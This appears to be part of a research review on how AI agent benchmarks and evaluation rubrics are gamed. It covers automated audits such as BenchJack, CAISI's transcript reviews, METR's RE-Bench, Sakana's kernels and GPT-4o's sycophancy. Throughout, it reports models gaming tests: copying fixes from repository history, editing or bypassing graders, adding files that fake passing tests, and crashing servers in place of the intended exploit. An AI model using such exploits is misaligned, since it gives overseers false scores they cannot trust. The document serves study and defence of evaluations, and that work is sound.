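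The experts foresaw a good deal before seeing any answers. Dietitians set minimum amounts of protein and limits on added sugar, and teachers specified which methods a hint should mention. When they read the answers, they found things they had missed. For example, one dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them.

But seeing the answers also seemed to shift people's standards towards those particular answers. Experts, members of the public and AI models all began to write criteria that described features of the answers, such as bullet points or an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real drift and how much resembles overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the general pattern. A criterion fitted too closely to one system's answers will favour that system, even if nobody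 intended it to.

The five AI models that wrote criteria for comparison did worst at spotting what was missing. They mostly described what was there, whereas people added rules to correct errors and omissions. In one case, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model added a criterion rewarding a breakdown of the next steps, so a tutor could score well by doing the pupil's work. These models date from 2024 and current ones may do better, but a team that lets a model draft its rubric should still check for this.

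Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if there is time, review them carefully afterwards. They haven't tested whether this leads to better scores, but it leaves a first version that no model's answers have influenced, which makes it easier to see if anyone later changes the criteria to suit the answers.

### Deadlines, experience and habit

Software testers have thought about these problems for longer than AI teams. In *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) interviewed twelve testers about what leads them to check stated behaviour or to look for failures. The study identified twenty influences in nine categories.

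Experience and time were the two main categories. Experience encouraged testers to look for failures and affected which of the two kinds of testing they did first. Time pressure made them more likely to check stated behaviour and strengthened other influences in that direction. Having other project members review the tests seemed to help. Salman and colleagues also suggest dividing test design and execution among several people, because different testers may notice different errors.

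These testers all worked in one setting, which had dedicated testing teams. The study doesn't cover developers who test their own code, which limits how well it applies to AI evaluation, because many people who evaluate AI products helped to build them.

Testers' explanations of their own behaviour also need checking against what they do. The interviewees said experience helped and time pressure hurt. Both seem to matter somewhat, but the experiments described earlier found the same habit in more expert testers and, in Salman's thesis, in people with plenty of time. Relying on the interviews alone could therefore lead to overestimating how much a longer deadline would help.

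Interviews will tend to exaggerate outside pressures and miss habits, because people notice deadlines more readily than tests they never thought of. The product teams and red-teamers talked a lot about managers, budgets and launches. Nobody is likely to tell an interviewer that they never thought to check whether a bad answer would pass, although eight of the nine developers using EvalGen behaved much as if they hadn't thought of it.

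A routine can make up for a habit that people don't notice. One of van der Maden's interviewees used system-theoretic process analysis, a safety engineering method that resembles threat modelling. The team lists outcomes it doesn't want, works out the hazards that could lead to them, and turns those into requirements. Each test matches a requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement the product doesn't meet. The interviewee was satisfied with the method, but one user's experience is weak evidence. The method doesn't assume an attacker, but a team could put "a useless system gets a high score" at the top of its list of unwanted outcomes and work down from there.

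### Barriers that recur

Several complaints came up in more than one study, but they don't all apply equally to criteria.

| Barrier | Who described it | Does it apply to attacking a criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Problems emerge too late to fix | Product teams, red-teamers | Less, if the team attacks the criterion before there is a system to score |
| Launches come first | Product teams, red-teamers, ethics staff | Yes, especially if a fix would lower a score already announced |
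| Teams choose measures for convenience or easy agreement | Product teams, including Microsoft's | Yes, directly |
| Testers keep to a list or specification | Red-teamers, software testers | Yes, because a rubric is also a list |
| Raising problems is risky | Red-teamers, ethics staff | Probably, though a working demonstration helps |

Lateness is the easiest of these barriers to avoid. Red-teamers can't attack a product until some version of it exists, but a team can attack a rubric as soon as it is written, before any model has passed it or anyone has announced a score. An engineer on a healthcare product told van der Maden and colleagues that evaluation tools should be in place before feature work starts, because the team then benefits from them throughout.

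The studies can't show how much any of these barriers matters, or whether removing one would lead people to find more loopholes. Most of the samples are small, and researchers often recruited through professional networks, which probably favours people who already care about evaluation. Some of the people with the most to say may not have taken part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Four participants refused to be recorded.

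The interviews may also understate how much today's evaluation teams need to think like attackers. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) points out that interview studies of AI-based software came before the shift to agents. Van der Maden's interviewees mostly worked on products that answer questions, hold conversations or summarise documents, and a team testing such a product has little reason to worry that it will edit the file its grader reads.

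## Audits that search published benchmarks for loopholes

People who build tests for AI agents have to guard against what an agent might edit, and anybody can check how well they did so because most of the best-known agent benchmarks are public. An auditor reads the tasks and the grading program, works out what the grader accepts, and tries to score highly without doing the tasks. The result doesn't depend on what the benchmark's authors remember or will admit, so audits are a useful check on interviews. But an audit doesn't show why the authors left the loopholes in.

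### The agent that did nothing

The simplest audit is a do-nothing baseline. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies one to τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can serve airline or shop customers. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The grader counts these tasks as passed if nothing in the booking system has changed. An agent that sends empty replies therefore passes all of them, which is 38% of the airline tasks and more than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

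Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which distinguishes two ways a score can mislead. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can succeed at a task if, and only if, it has the skill being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader gives a pass if, and only if, the agent has succeeded. The checklist also covers how openly a benchmark's limits are reported. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

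They also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while its developers were still working on it. In trial runs, agents passed one type of attack every time. Somebody questioned this run of successes, which led to the discovery that agents could reach the target server by a shortcut. Eight of the nine developers using EvalGen tended to skip this kind of check. For another type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log without checking that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

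### BenchJack

Reading every grader by hand is slow, so a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built an AI agent to do it. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes the group's April 2026 scan. Without solving any tasks, the agent scored 100% or very close to it on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

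A month later the group published a fuller study of ten benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, call their auditing program BenchJack. It directs an AI coding agent through three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent sets up the benchmark and maps how it works, including where the scoring happens and where the grader handles anything that the tested system could have changed.
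2. **Flaw scan.** The agent looks for eight classes of flaw and records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects.
3. **Exploit construction.** The agent builds a working attack, runs it and keeps improving it to raise the score.

An attack by BenchJack has to start the benchmark in the official way, leave its files alone until the run begins, and use only information and actions available to a model during the test. Otherwise, BenchJack could succeed by rewriting the grader beforehand, which would not show that a model could exploit the benchmark during the test.

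Wang and colleagues drew the eight classes from past incidents, such as models copying SWE-bench solutions out of a project's version history.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent works in the same environment as the grader and can interfere with it |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text from the agent as if it were part of its own program |
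| Judge manipulation | An answer can contain instructions that sway an AI grader |
| Weak text matching | An answer passes if it contains the right word, whatever else it contains |
| Logic gaps | The grader skips a check, or treats an error as a pass |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results or files that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require, such as unrestricted internet access |

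A few of these combine in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The grader runs its tests in the same container (a sealed-off software environment) as the agent's code and relies on the results reported there. Before running the tests, it restores the original test files but leaves other files that the agent has added. One added nine-line file made every test appear to pass.

BenchJack's attacks got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task. The attack worked on only one kind, about a third of the total. On OSWorld, the April attack had scored 73%, but BenchJack's attack worked on the whole benchmark, so the April failures had not shown that the remaining tasks were sound.

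The program also reported 219 distinct flaws. This count is less reliable than the scores because it includes everything the scan flagged, even weaknesses that were not exploitable in isolation. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single benchmark-wide flaw could do more damage than dozens of faulty tasks.

BenchJack's near-perfect scores don't mean that published scores are fake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown models using BenchJack's attacks in normal runs, and that some might be hard for a model to devise. BenchJack could also read the grader's code, which a model taking the test often can't.

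Attackers do much worse when they cannot see the grader's code. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Three leading models were told to find a shortcut for each task without seeing this code, and they gamed 22% of the tasks. In a similar audit of 1,968 tasks, described in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), the figure was 16%.

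The lower figures are a better guide to what a model might happen to find unprompted, although these models had been told to cheat. BenchJack's figures better show what a determined developer could do, since anyone can read a public benchmark's grader.

### Repairs that held and repairs that didn't

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair all ten benchmarks, and ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks. But BenchJack found new ones, and the share of tasks it could game fell by more than half on only four benchmarks.

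| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks gamed at first | Tasks gamed after one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | A mixture of tasks | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software repairs | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | Managing computer networks | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 100% | 80% |
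| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | Very long software projects | 100% | 100% |

A team that had only rerun the old attacks would have concluded that nearly everything was fixed.

Some clever repairs still failed. On Terminal-Bench, the repaired grader wrapped the test results in a secret code so that an agent couldn't slip in fake ones. But the agent still had full control of the machine, so it could replace the program that produced the results, and its fake results were then wrapped in the code too. On SkillsBench, the repair deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the attacker made its files bigger.

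According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of a repair holding was whether the grader's evidence came from somewhere the agent couldn't tamper with. If the agent and the grader share a machine, the agent can usually get around whatever the repairer adds. They describe such flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone".

This is the audits' best argument for thinking like an attacker early. Before writing the grader, a team can ask which of its inputs an agent could alter, and decide to run it outside the agent's environment. If the team asks after release, it may have to rebuild the benchmark, and old scores may no longer be comparable with new ones.

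The four benchmarks at the top of the table went through further rounds of attack and repair. Within three rounds, BenchJack could game fewer than 10% of the tasks on each benchmark, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. However, Wang and colleagues chose these four because the first repairs had worked on them, so the result doesn't show what further rounds would achieve on other benchmarks. WebArena and OSWorld may also still have loopholes that BenchJack missed.

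The share of gameable tasks is itself a metric that a repairer can game, because a grader that fails everybody has no loopholes. One OSWorld repair gave an automatic zero on any task whose expected answer came from the machine the agent controlled, so honest agents failed along with cheats. An MLE-bench repair required scores to beat the gold-medal threshold instead of equalling it. Wang and colleagues count this repair among those that worked, although in one competition the threshold was a perfect score, so nobody could win gold any more.

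Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often this happens. An AI model wrote new tests to close loopholes in SWE-bench Verified, and 61.9% of those tests rejected the project's own correct fix. An AI judge reported that seven tasks had been repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one had been. A repaired criterion therefore needs to be checked against both the known cheats and answers that everybody agrees are good. The hacker-fixer study did check that honest agents still performed as well after its repairs, which lowered the success rate of new attacks on Terminal-Bench from 39% to 17%.

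Wang and colleagues offer an Agent-Eval Checklist of 30 yes-or-no items to help benchmark developers avoid these loopholes. Most of it is ordinary security practice, such as running the grader outside the agent's environment and keeping reference answers out of the agent's reach. It also includes running a do-nothing agent on every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw, which would have caught the problem in τ-bench. Reviewers should ask "what if the agent controlled this?" about each input that the scoring program reads.

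That question resembles the one that helped auditors plan for fraud, because it leads people to think of a particular attack instead of just being vigilant in general. Wang and colleagues tested their program, but they didn't test whether people who use the checklist find more loopholes.

### Tests that reject good work

A benchmark can also be faulty because it rejects correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, partly because an audit had found many flawed tests. Accounts of that audit conflict. Wang and colleagues describe it as finding tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, as does Rajan.

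OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

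OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit was also unlikely to find loopholes, because a model tends not to keep failing a problem it can pass by cheating.

OpenAI also found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible, apparently because the model had seen details of the real fixes in training. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

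Tu, Wang and colleagues (*Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, 2026) used AI models to look for faults of both kinds, though they mostly found tests that penalise good work. Their program, BenchGuard, compares a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment, and reports inconsistencies. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers confirmed. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the grader searched the list for the drugs' ordinary names. Nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark over several rounds but missed this mismatch.

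Tu and colleagues also tried the program on 50 biology tasks that independent experts had already reviewed, revising 17 of them. Between them, five models found the exact cause of 20 of the 24 issues the experts had fixed, although the best single model found only 13. The models also found an issue that the experts had missed in one reference solution. It left out two samples that the instructions didn't mention, so anyone who followed the instructions would get a different answer.

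Their explanation is that authors become attached to their own solution and forget that other people don't know what they know. The person who dropped the two samples presumably had a good reason and no longer saw it as a choice that needed explaining. Tu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it could also account for loopholes, because an author who always pictures the intended solution may overlook both the honest alternative and the cheat.

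The larger surveys also seem to find many unfair tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports critical issues in more than a quarter of the tasks from 168 benchmarks. Leaving out the flawed tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%, as one would expect if good work had been marked wrong on many of those tasks.

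### Did the authors think about cheating?

Wang and colleagues conclude that evaluation pipelines "have not internalized an adversarial mindset". The history of SWE-bench Verified supports this. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists overly specific tests and vague problem descriptions among the faults OpenAI was trying to remove. Both can make a good solution fail, but with that many reviews, the engineers could also have looked for ways a bad solution might pass.

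But some benchmark designers had clearly thought about cheating. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent couldn't read the tests without the password, but it could replace them. MLE-bench kept its test answers private, but an agent could reconstruct them from public data because the program that set them aside made the same "random" selection every time. On several FrontierSWE tasks, an agent could turn off the checks against cheating by creating a particular hidden file.

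These benchmark designers had imagined a cheat and blocked the obvious move, but they don't seem to have asked what the cheat would try next. They seem to have begun thinking adversarially and stopped early, perhaps because nobody had the job of continuing. Saying they had "no adversarial mindset" is therefore too strong.

Cost is a rival explanation, though it explains a lack of repairs better than a lack of searches. Tu and colleagues' audit of 50 tasks with five models cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes. Benchmark developers in 2023 couldn't buy such an audit, but they could have run a do-nothing agent for very little money. Repairs take more work. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and could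 still game 23. The time spent on repairs fits the invented example of the busy engineer, who lost more by finding a loophole than by looking for one.

Perhaps the benchmarks were good enough for the agents of their day, since a test suite can become easier to game as agents improve, even if nobody changes it. Rajan has some evidence for this. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of a sample of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a solution that behaved differently from the real fix, compared with 57.8% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. Many of those differences were in unusual cases. Counting only behaviour that the bug report described, the figures were 8.2% and 21.8%.

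That is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because newer benchmarks are no safer than older ones. FrontierSWE and SkillsBench both date from 2026, when reports of models cheating were already common, and repairs barely helped either of them. WebArena and AgentBench date from 2023 and were among the easiest to repair. Ten benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign here that benchmark authors learned from their predecessors. A benchmark's age also doesn't excuse a grader that passes an agent for doing nothing.

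The hardest explanation to rule out is that authors knew about the loopholes and accepted them. This can be reasonable, since a benchmark meant for researchers testing their own systems honestly may not need to withstand sabotage. Zhu and colleagues accept that authors can't always avoid flaws, but ask them to disclose the flaws and estimate their effect on scores. For eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed, the authors hadn't acknowledged the weaknesses, but this doesn't show whether they had missed them or had noticed them and kept quiet.

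Hao Wang, who led the Berkeley work, told Buntz that many agent benchmarks skip the design stage included in older methods of building software. If so, their developers may be able to think like attackers but have no stage in the project when anyone is expected to do so.

The audits can't settle this, because the auditors examined programs, not people. Tu and colleagues did ask benchmark authors to confirm the defects found in their audit, and an auditor who does that could learn more with little extra work by also asking whether the authors had known about the defects.

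## Organisations' own accounts of criteria that were gamed

The people who wrote a criterion know things that an auditor has to guess, such as what they meant to measure and whether anyone had noticed the flaw in it. Since early 2025, several organisations have published accounts of how AI systems or companies gamed their criteria. Some did so because outsiders had already found the problem.

### CAISI's search through its own logs

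In 2025 CAISI searched the transcripts of its past agent evaluations for cheating it had missed. There were too many for people to read, so it used AI reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method. Three models read each transcript alongside the original score, the intended solution and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. People checked every case in which cheating had succeeded.

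| Benchmark | What earned a pass | What CAISI wanted to measure | How some agents passed | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Submitting a secret string, the "flag" | Skill at breaking into a system or analysing its files | Finding the flag or a walkthrough online (GPT-5 three times, o3 once) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Code that passes the unit tests | Skill at repairing bugs | Reading a later version of the program (o3 twice) | 0.1% |
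| SWE-bench Verified | Code that passes the unit tests | Skill at repairing bugs | Removing checks, or writing code to suit the tests (o4-mini five times) | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, private version | A set effect on a server, such as a crash | Skill at exploiting one known vulnerability | Causing the effect some other way (at least five models) | 4.8% |

Hamin and Edelman give these percentages as lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. The models tested are now at least a year old. The percentages are also averages across models, which can hide differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had one run of 498 tasks from each of five models. All five cases of code written to suit the tests came from o4-mini. They raised its score by a percentage point, which could be enough to change the order of two closely matched models in a ranking.

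On CVE-Bench, several models from different companies passed the same few tasks without exploiting the vulnerability, so the fault is probably in the tasks.

CAISI found that attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. All 14 models it checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess the flag without solving the challenge, and some did so in most of their runs, but none guessed correctly. Several models edited SWE-bench's tests, but the grader undid the edits before scoring. o3 also tried adding a file to make the tests load a newer version of the program. That failed too, but BenchJack's successful attack on the same benchmark in 2026 also relied on an added file. Teams that check only the passing runs will miss failed attempts like these, which indicate where to look for loopholes.

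### The old rule and the new one

CAISI also found faults in its own instructions. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the old and new wording for CVE-Bench.

The old rule limited agents to the information, files and machines that CAISI had provided. It included a warning that CAISI would monitor them, and that an agent that looked up public exploits or more details of the vulnerability would "fail the interview". The rule was too broad because, taken literally, it stopped agents from downloading the source code of the program they were attacking, which human researchers often do and CAISI considered reasonable.

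More importantly, the old rule never told agents that they had to use the vulnerability. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially built request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent a stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and it passed. The rule covered only where agents got their information, so it guarded against solution contamination but not grader gaming.

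Under the new rule, agents may download and inspect the source code but may not look up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. A second new rule requires them to cause the outcome by exploiting the vulnerability described, so crashing the server another way counts as a failure.

The new wording still leaves one case unclear. An agent can download a repaired version of the program and compare it with the vulnerable one to find the flaw, and it is unclear whether this counts as looking up information about the vulnerability. CAISI now limits agents on its cybersecurity tests to installing software packages and visiting approved sites. This may help, but installing a package is one of the ways o3 obtained later code on SWE-bench.

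The automatic grader can't enforce the second rule either, because it checks only what has happened to the server. CAISI therefore advises evaluators to back up their rules by reviewing transcripts or adding an AI judge that fails any run that breaks the rules. It is also adopting changes by CVE-Bench's developers that protect the servers against some of these shortcuts.

Clearer rules led CAISI's AI reviewers to raise fewer false alarms, a benefit CAISI could observe directly. Earlier, it had found unclear lines in the reviewers' rubric by looking at cases where they disagreed. An evaluation team could do the same with a draft criterion by giving several graders the same borderline answers and rewriting the lines that lead them to disagree.

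### METR and the copied model

Clearer rules may do less to restrain the model. METR reported in 2025 that models had gamed RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. One task scores an agent on how fast it can make a model-training script run. METR wanted to see whether agents could find a quicker way to train, but an agent can get an excellent time by copying an already trained reference model, which leaves the script with almost nothing to do.

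METR's own staff found models cheating in their runs. According to CAISI, the staff saw models change tests or scoring code and obtain existing answers, "often successfully".

A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later repeated the training task with OpenAI's o3. The model cheated in all ten runs. Telling the agent explicitly that it had to train and couldn't copy a reference model didn't help. Threatening disqualification for any attempt at cheating reduced the number to three runs in ten.

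With ten runs per version, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. An AI judge decided what counted as cheating and may have missed subtler methods. The participant called the warning "effective but brittle", which fits Kouremetis's results.

If this result is typical, a precise rule is useful mainly because graders and readers can use it to decide what to count as a failure. METR's three 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol help readers in a similar way.

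### Looking up the repair in the project's history

SWE-bench Verified was meant to measure whether agents could work out a bug fix themselves, not just pass the tests. Each task therefore contained a copy of the project, reset to just before someone fixed the bug.

Programmers usually keep a project's code in Git, a system that stores every change. SWE-bench's setup restored the files to an earlier version and removed the link to the project's online repository, but the local copy's history could still contain later changes, including the fix the agent was meant to write. An agent could find them by searching that history.

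An engineer at Epoch AI, a research group that runs many public benchmarks, had already noted this risk while shrinking the software packages needed to run SWE-bench. In a side note, the engineer questioned whether the packages should include the code history at all and described two ways a model might reach the later changes. The engineer thought this was unlikely to be a problem with models at the time but might become one, and left the history in because the packages had to match the originals.

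This is a rare record of somebody thinking of a loophole and leaving it open. The engineer had no reason to fear speaking up, and published the idea. But closing the loophole would have conflicted with the engineer's own task, the benchmark belonged to someone else, and nobody was responsible for acting on the idea.

Users of the benchmark later found agents doing what the note had described. SWE-bench's maintainers then removed the later changes from new versions of the test environment. The project also publishes logs of the runs submitted to its leaderboard, which, according to CAISI, let outsiders work out how much the loophole had affected earlier results. CAISI searched its own logs too and found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had looked at some later changes, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

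In November 2025 SWE-bench (2025) published a broader check for copying. A script removes comments, then checks whether every block of the official fix appears word for word in a submission. On SWE-bench Verified, submissions matched the official fix on 6.7% of tasks on average, and no normal submission matched on more than 13%. One submission, Honeycomb, seemed to match on 78.7%, although it had solved far fewer tasks than that. Its file contained 2,236 answers for a benchmark of 500 tasks, and only 16 of the answers to those 500 matched. The most likely explanation was that someone had uploaded official solutions by mistake.

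The maintainers planned to run the script on every submission and ask for an explanation when more than 20% of answers matched. A system could game this criterion too. The script would miss a copied fix if the agent had renamed one variable. Even an agent that copied 50 fixes exactly, on top of the usual 34 or so matches, would reach only about 17%. The check is good at catching gross copying and clerical errors, but a low match rate doesn't show that a model worked honestly.

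### The same loophole in 2026

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, describes how a sudden jump in scores led the company's staff to look for cheating. They found a loophole in SWE-bench Pro that somebody had reported the year before. Other benchmarks built in the same way had the same loophole. Poolside found it in one of them and shared fixes with the benchmark authors.

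Cheating of this kind also seems to have become much more common. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix, instead of working one out, in 63% of the tasks it solved. The model's score dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted internet access.

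That 63% is a share of successful runs on a harder benchmark, while CAISI's figures are shares of all runs, so the two aren't directly comparable. Cursor also promotes its own benchmark and gains if people lose faith in the public ones. But CAISI found only two successful look-ups in nearly 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified with internet access switched on. A difference in method is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and a team that relied on the 2025 rates today would badly underestimate the problem.

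Superconductor, a small company that sells tools for running coding agents, audited the work logs from its own benchmark. It found 12 runs in which agents had searched for the original fix, ten of them by Grok 4.5. The company now deletes later history before an agent starts and blocks direct web access. It keeps the earlier history, which a programmer would normally have. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions. The precaution in the engineer's side note has in effect become standard practice, but only after agents had used the loophole.

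### Sakana's very fast programs

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) quotes the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary versions. Sakana wanted programs that did the same calculation in less time, and a kernel scored well if it passed a correctness check and ran quickly.

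An outside reader tested some of the kernels and found that they didn't perform as claimed. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let it skip the correctness check. In a correction reposted in *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked the reader by username and apologised. It said it had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, had made its checks more robust and was revising its paper.

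In their revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their newer system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark, and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with loopholes. Some of the cheating kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster.

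METR had already found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. In some, the correct outputs were so close to zero that wrong answers could fall within the checker's tolerance. In others, the outputs hardly changed between sets of random inputs. Running a kernel that returned only zeros would have been a quick test for the first fault. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that tries several inputs and starting conditions and measures speed in more than one way. They also use AI models to screen kernels for errors before testing them on a chip. These screeners were right between 73% and 82% of the time on small samples, so they are useful for filtering kernels but can't replace testing on the chip.

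In February, Sakana apologised for its own oversight, but on its page for the revised paper it attributes the loopholes to "existing kernel generation benchmarks" and doesn't mention the original claim. KernelBench did have loopholes, but Sakana chose to announce a hundredfold gain without finding out how the kernels had achieved it.

*KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's makers at Scaling Intelligence Lab, suggests comparing each result with what the hardware can physically do, a check that might have stopped the announcement. If a kernel has to read 2 gigabytes from a chip's memory, and the chip can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, the kernel needs at least a thousandth of a second. A kernel timed at half that must have skipped some of the work. The check catches only impossible results, so it would miss a cheat that claimed a modest gain. The lab also reports that new exploits appear whenever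 it patches the old ones, and strongly recommends inspecting high-scoring outputs by hand.

### What OpenAI's testers sensed

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which meant that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is more useful than most such accounts because it describes a decision OpenAI made as well as the model's fault.

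Before a launch, OpenAI ran safety tests and fixed tests of maths, coding and conversation. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and the A/B users seemed to like the model. OpenAI wanted a helpful model that followed its Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

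The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to OpenAI's training signals. Training had pushed the model towards whatever pleased people in the moment, and a test that shares a weakness with the training signal will tend to miss behaviour that exploits it. OpenAI says the ratings were only one of several changes that may have combined to cause the problem.

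Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of these subjective impressions. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The theory of silence doesn't explain this case well, because the testers spoke up but the organisation gave more weight to the numbers. The testers might have been more persuasive with a specific example, such as a transcript in which the model praised an obviously ruinous plan.

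By the Sunday after the launch, users' feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

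The new rule is hard to judge because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease carried little information. The rule will also have no effect unless somebody is willing to apply it in the week of a launch even though the metrics look good.

### Choosing which score to publish

Companies can gain from a loophole in the rules for submitting results without their models behaving unusually. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads a rival by d points on the Arena's scale has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of beating it, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

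Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard meant to show which models people prefer. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an outside study, its operators let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In the study's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The best score also rose in experiments on the real leaderboard, even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

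Part of such a gain is luck. Suppose a company submits ten identical models, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of about 10 points. The best score will be about 15 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is more than luck is likely to produce once thousands of people have voted. A gain that large would mostly come from picking a version that voters actually preferred, though the company would still have had nine more chances than a rival that submitted one model.

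The leaderboard's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the numbers behind the 100-point figure were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. It also puts the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9%, compared with the study's 8.8%, and attributes the difference to the study's omission of models such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena said it was working with the researchers to amend their claims. The Decoder reports that LMArena was also considering some of their recommendations, including a fairer way of choosing which models users see.

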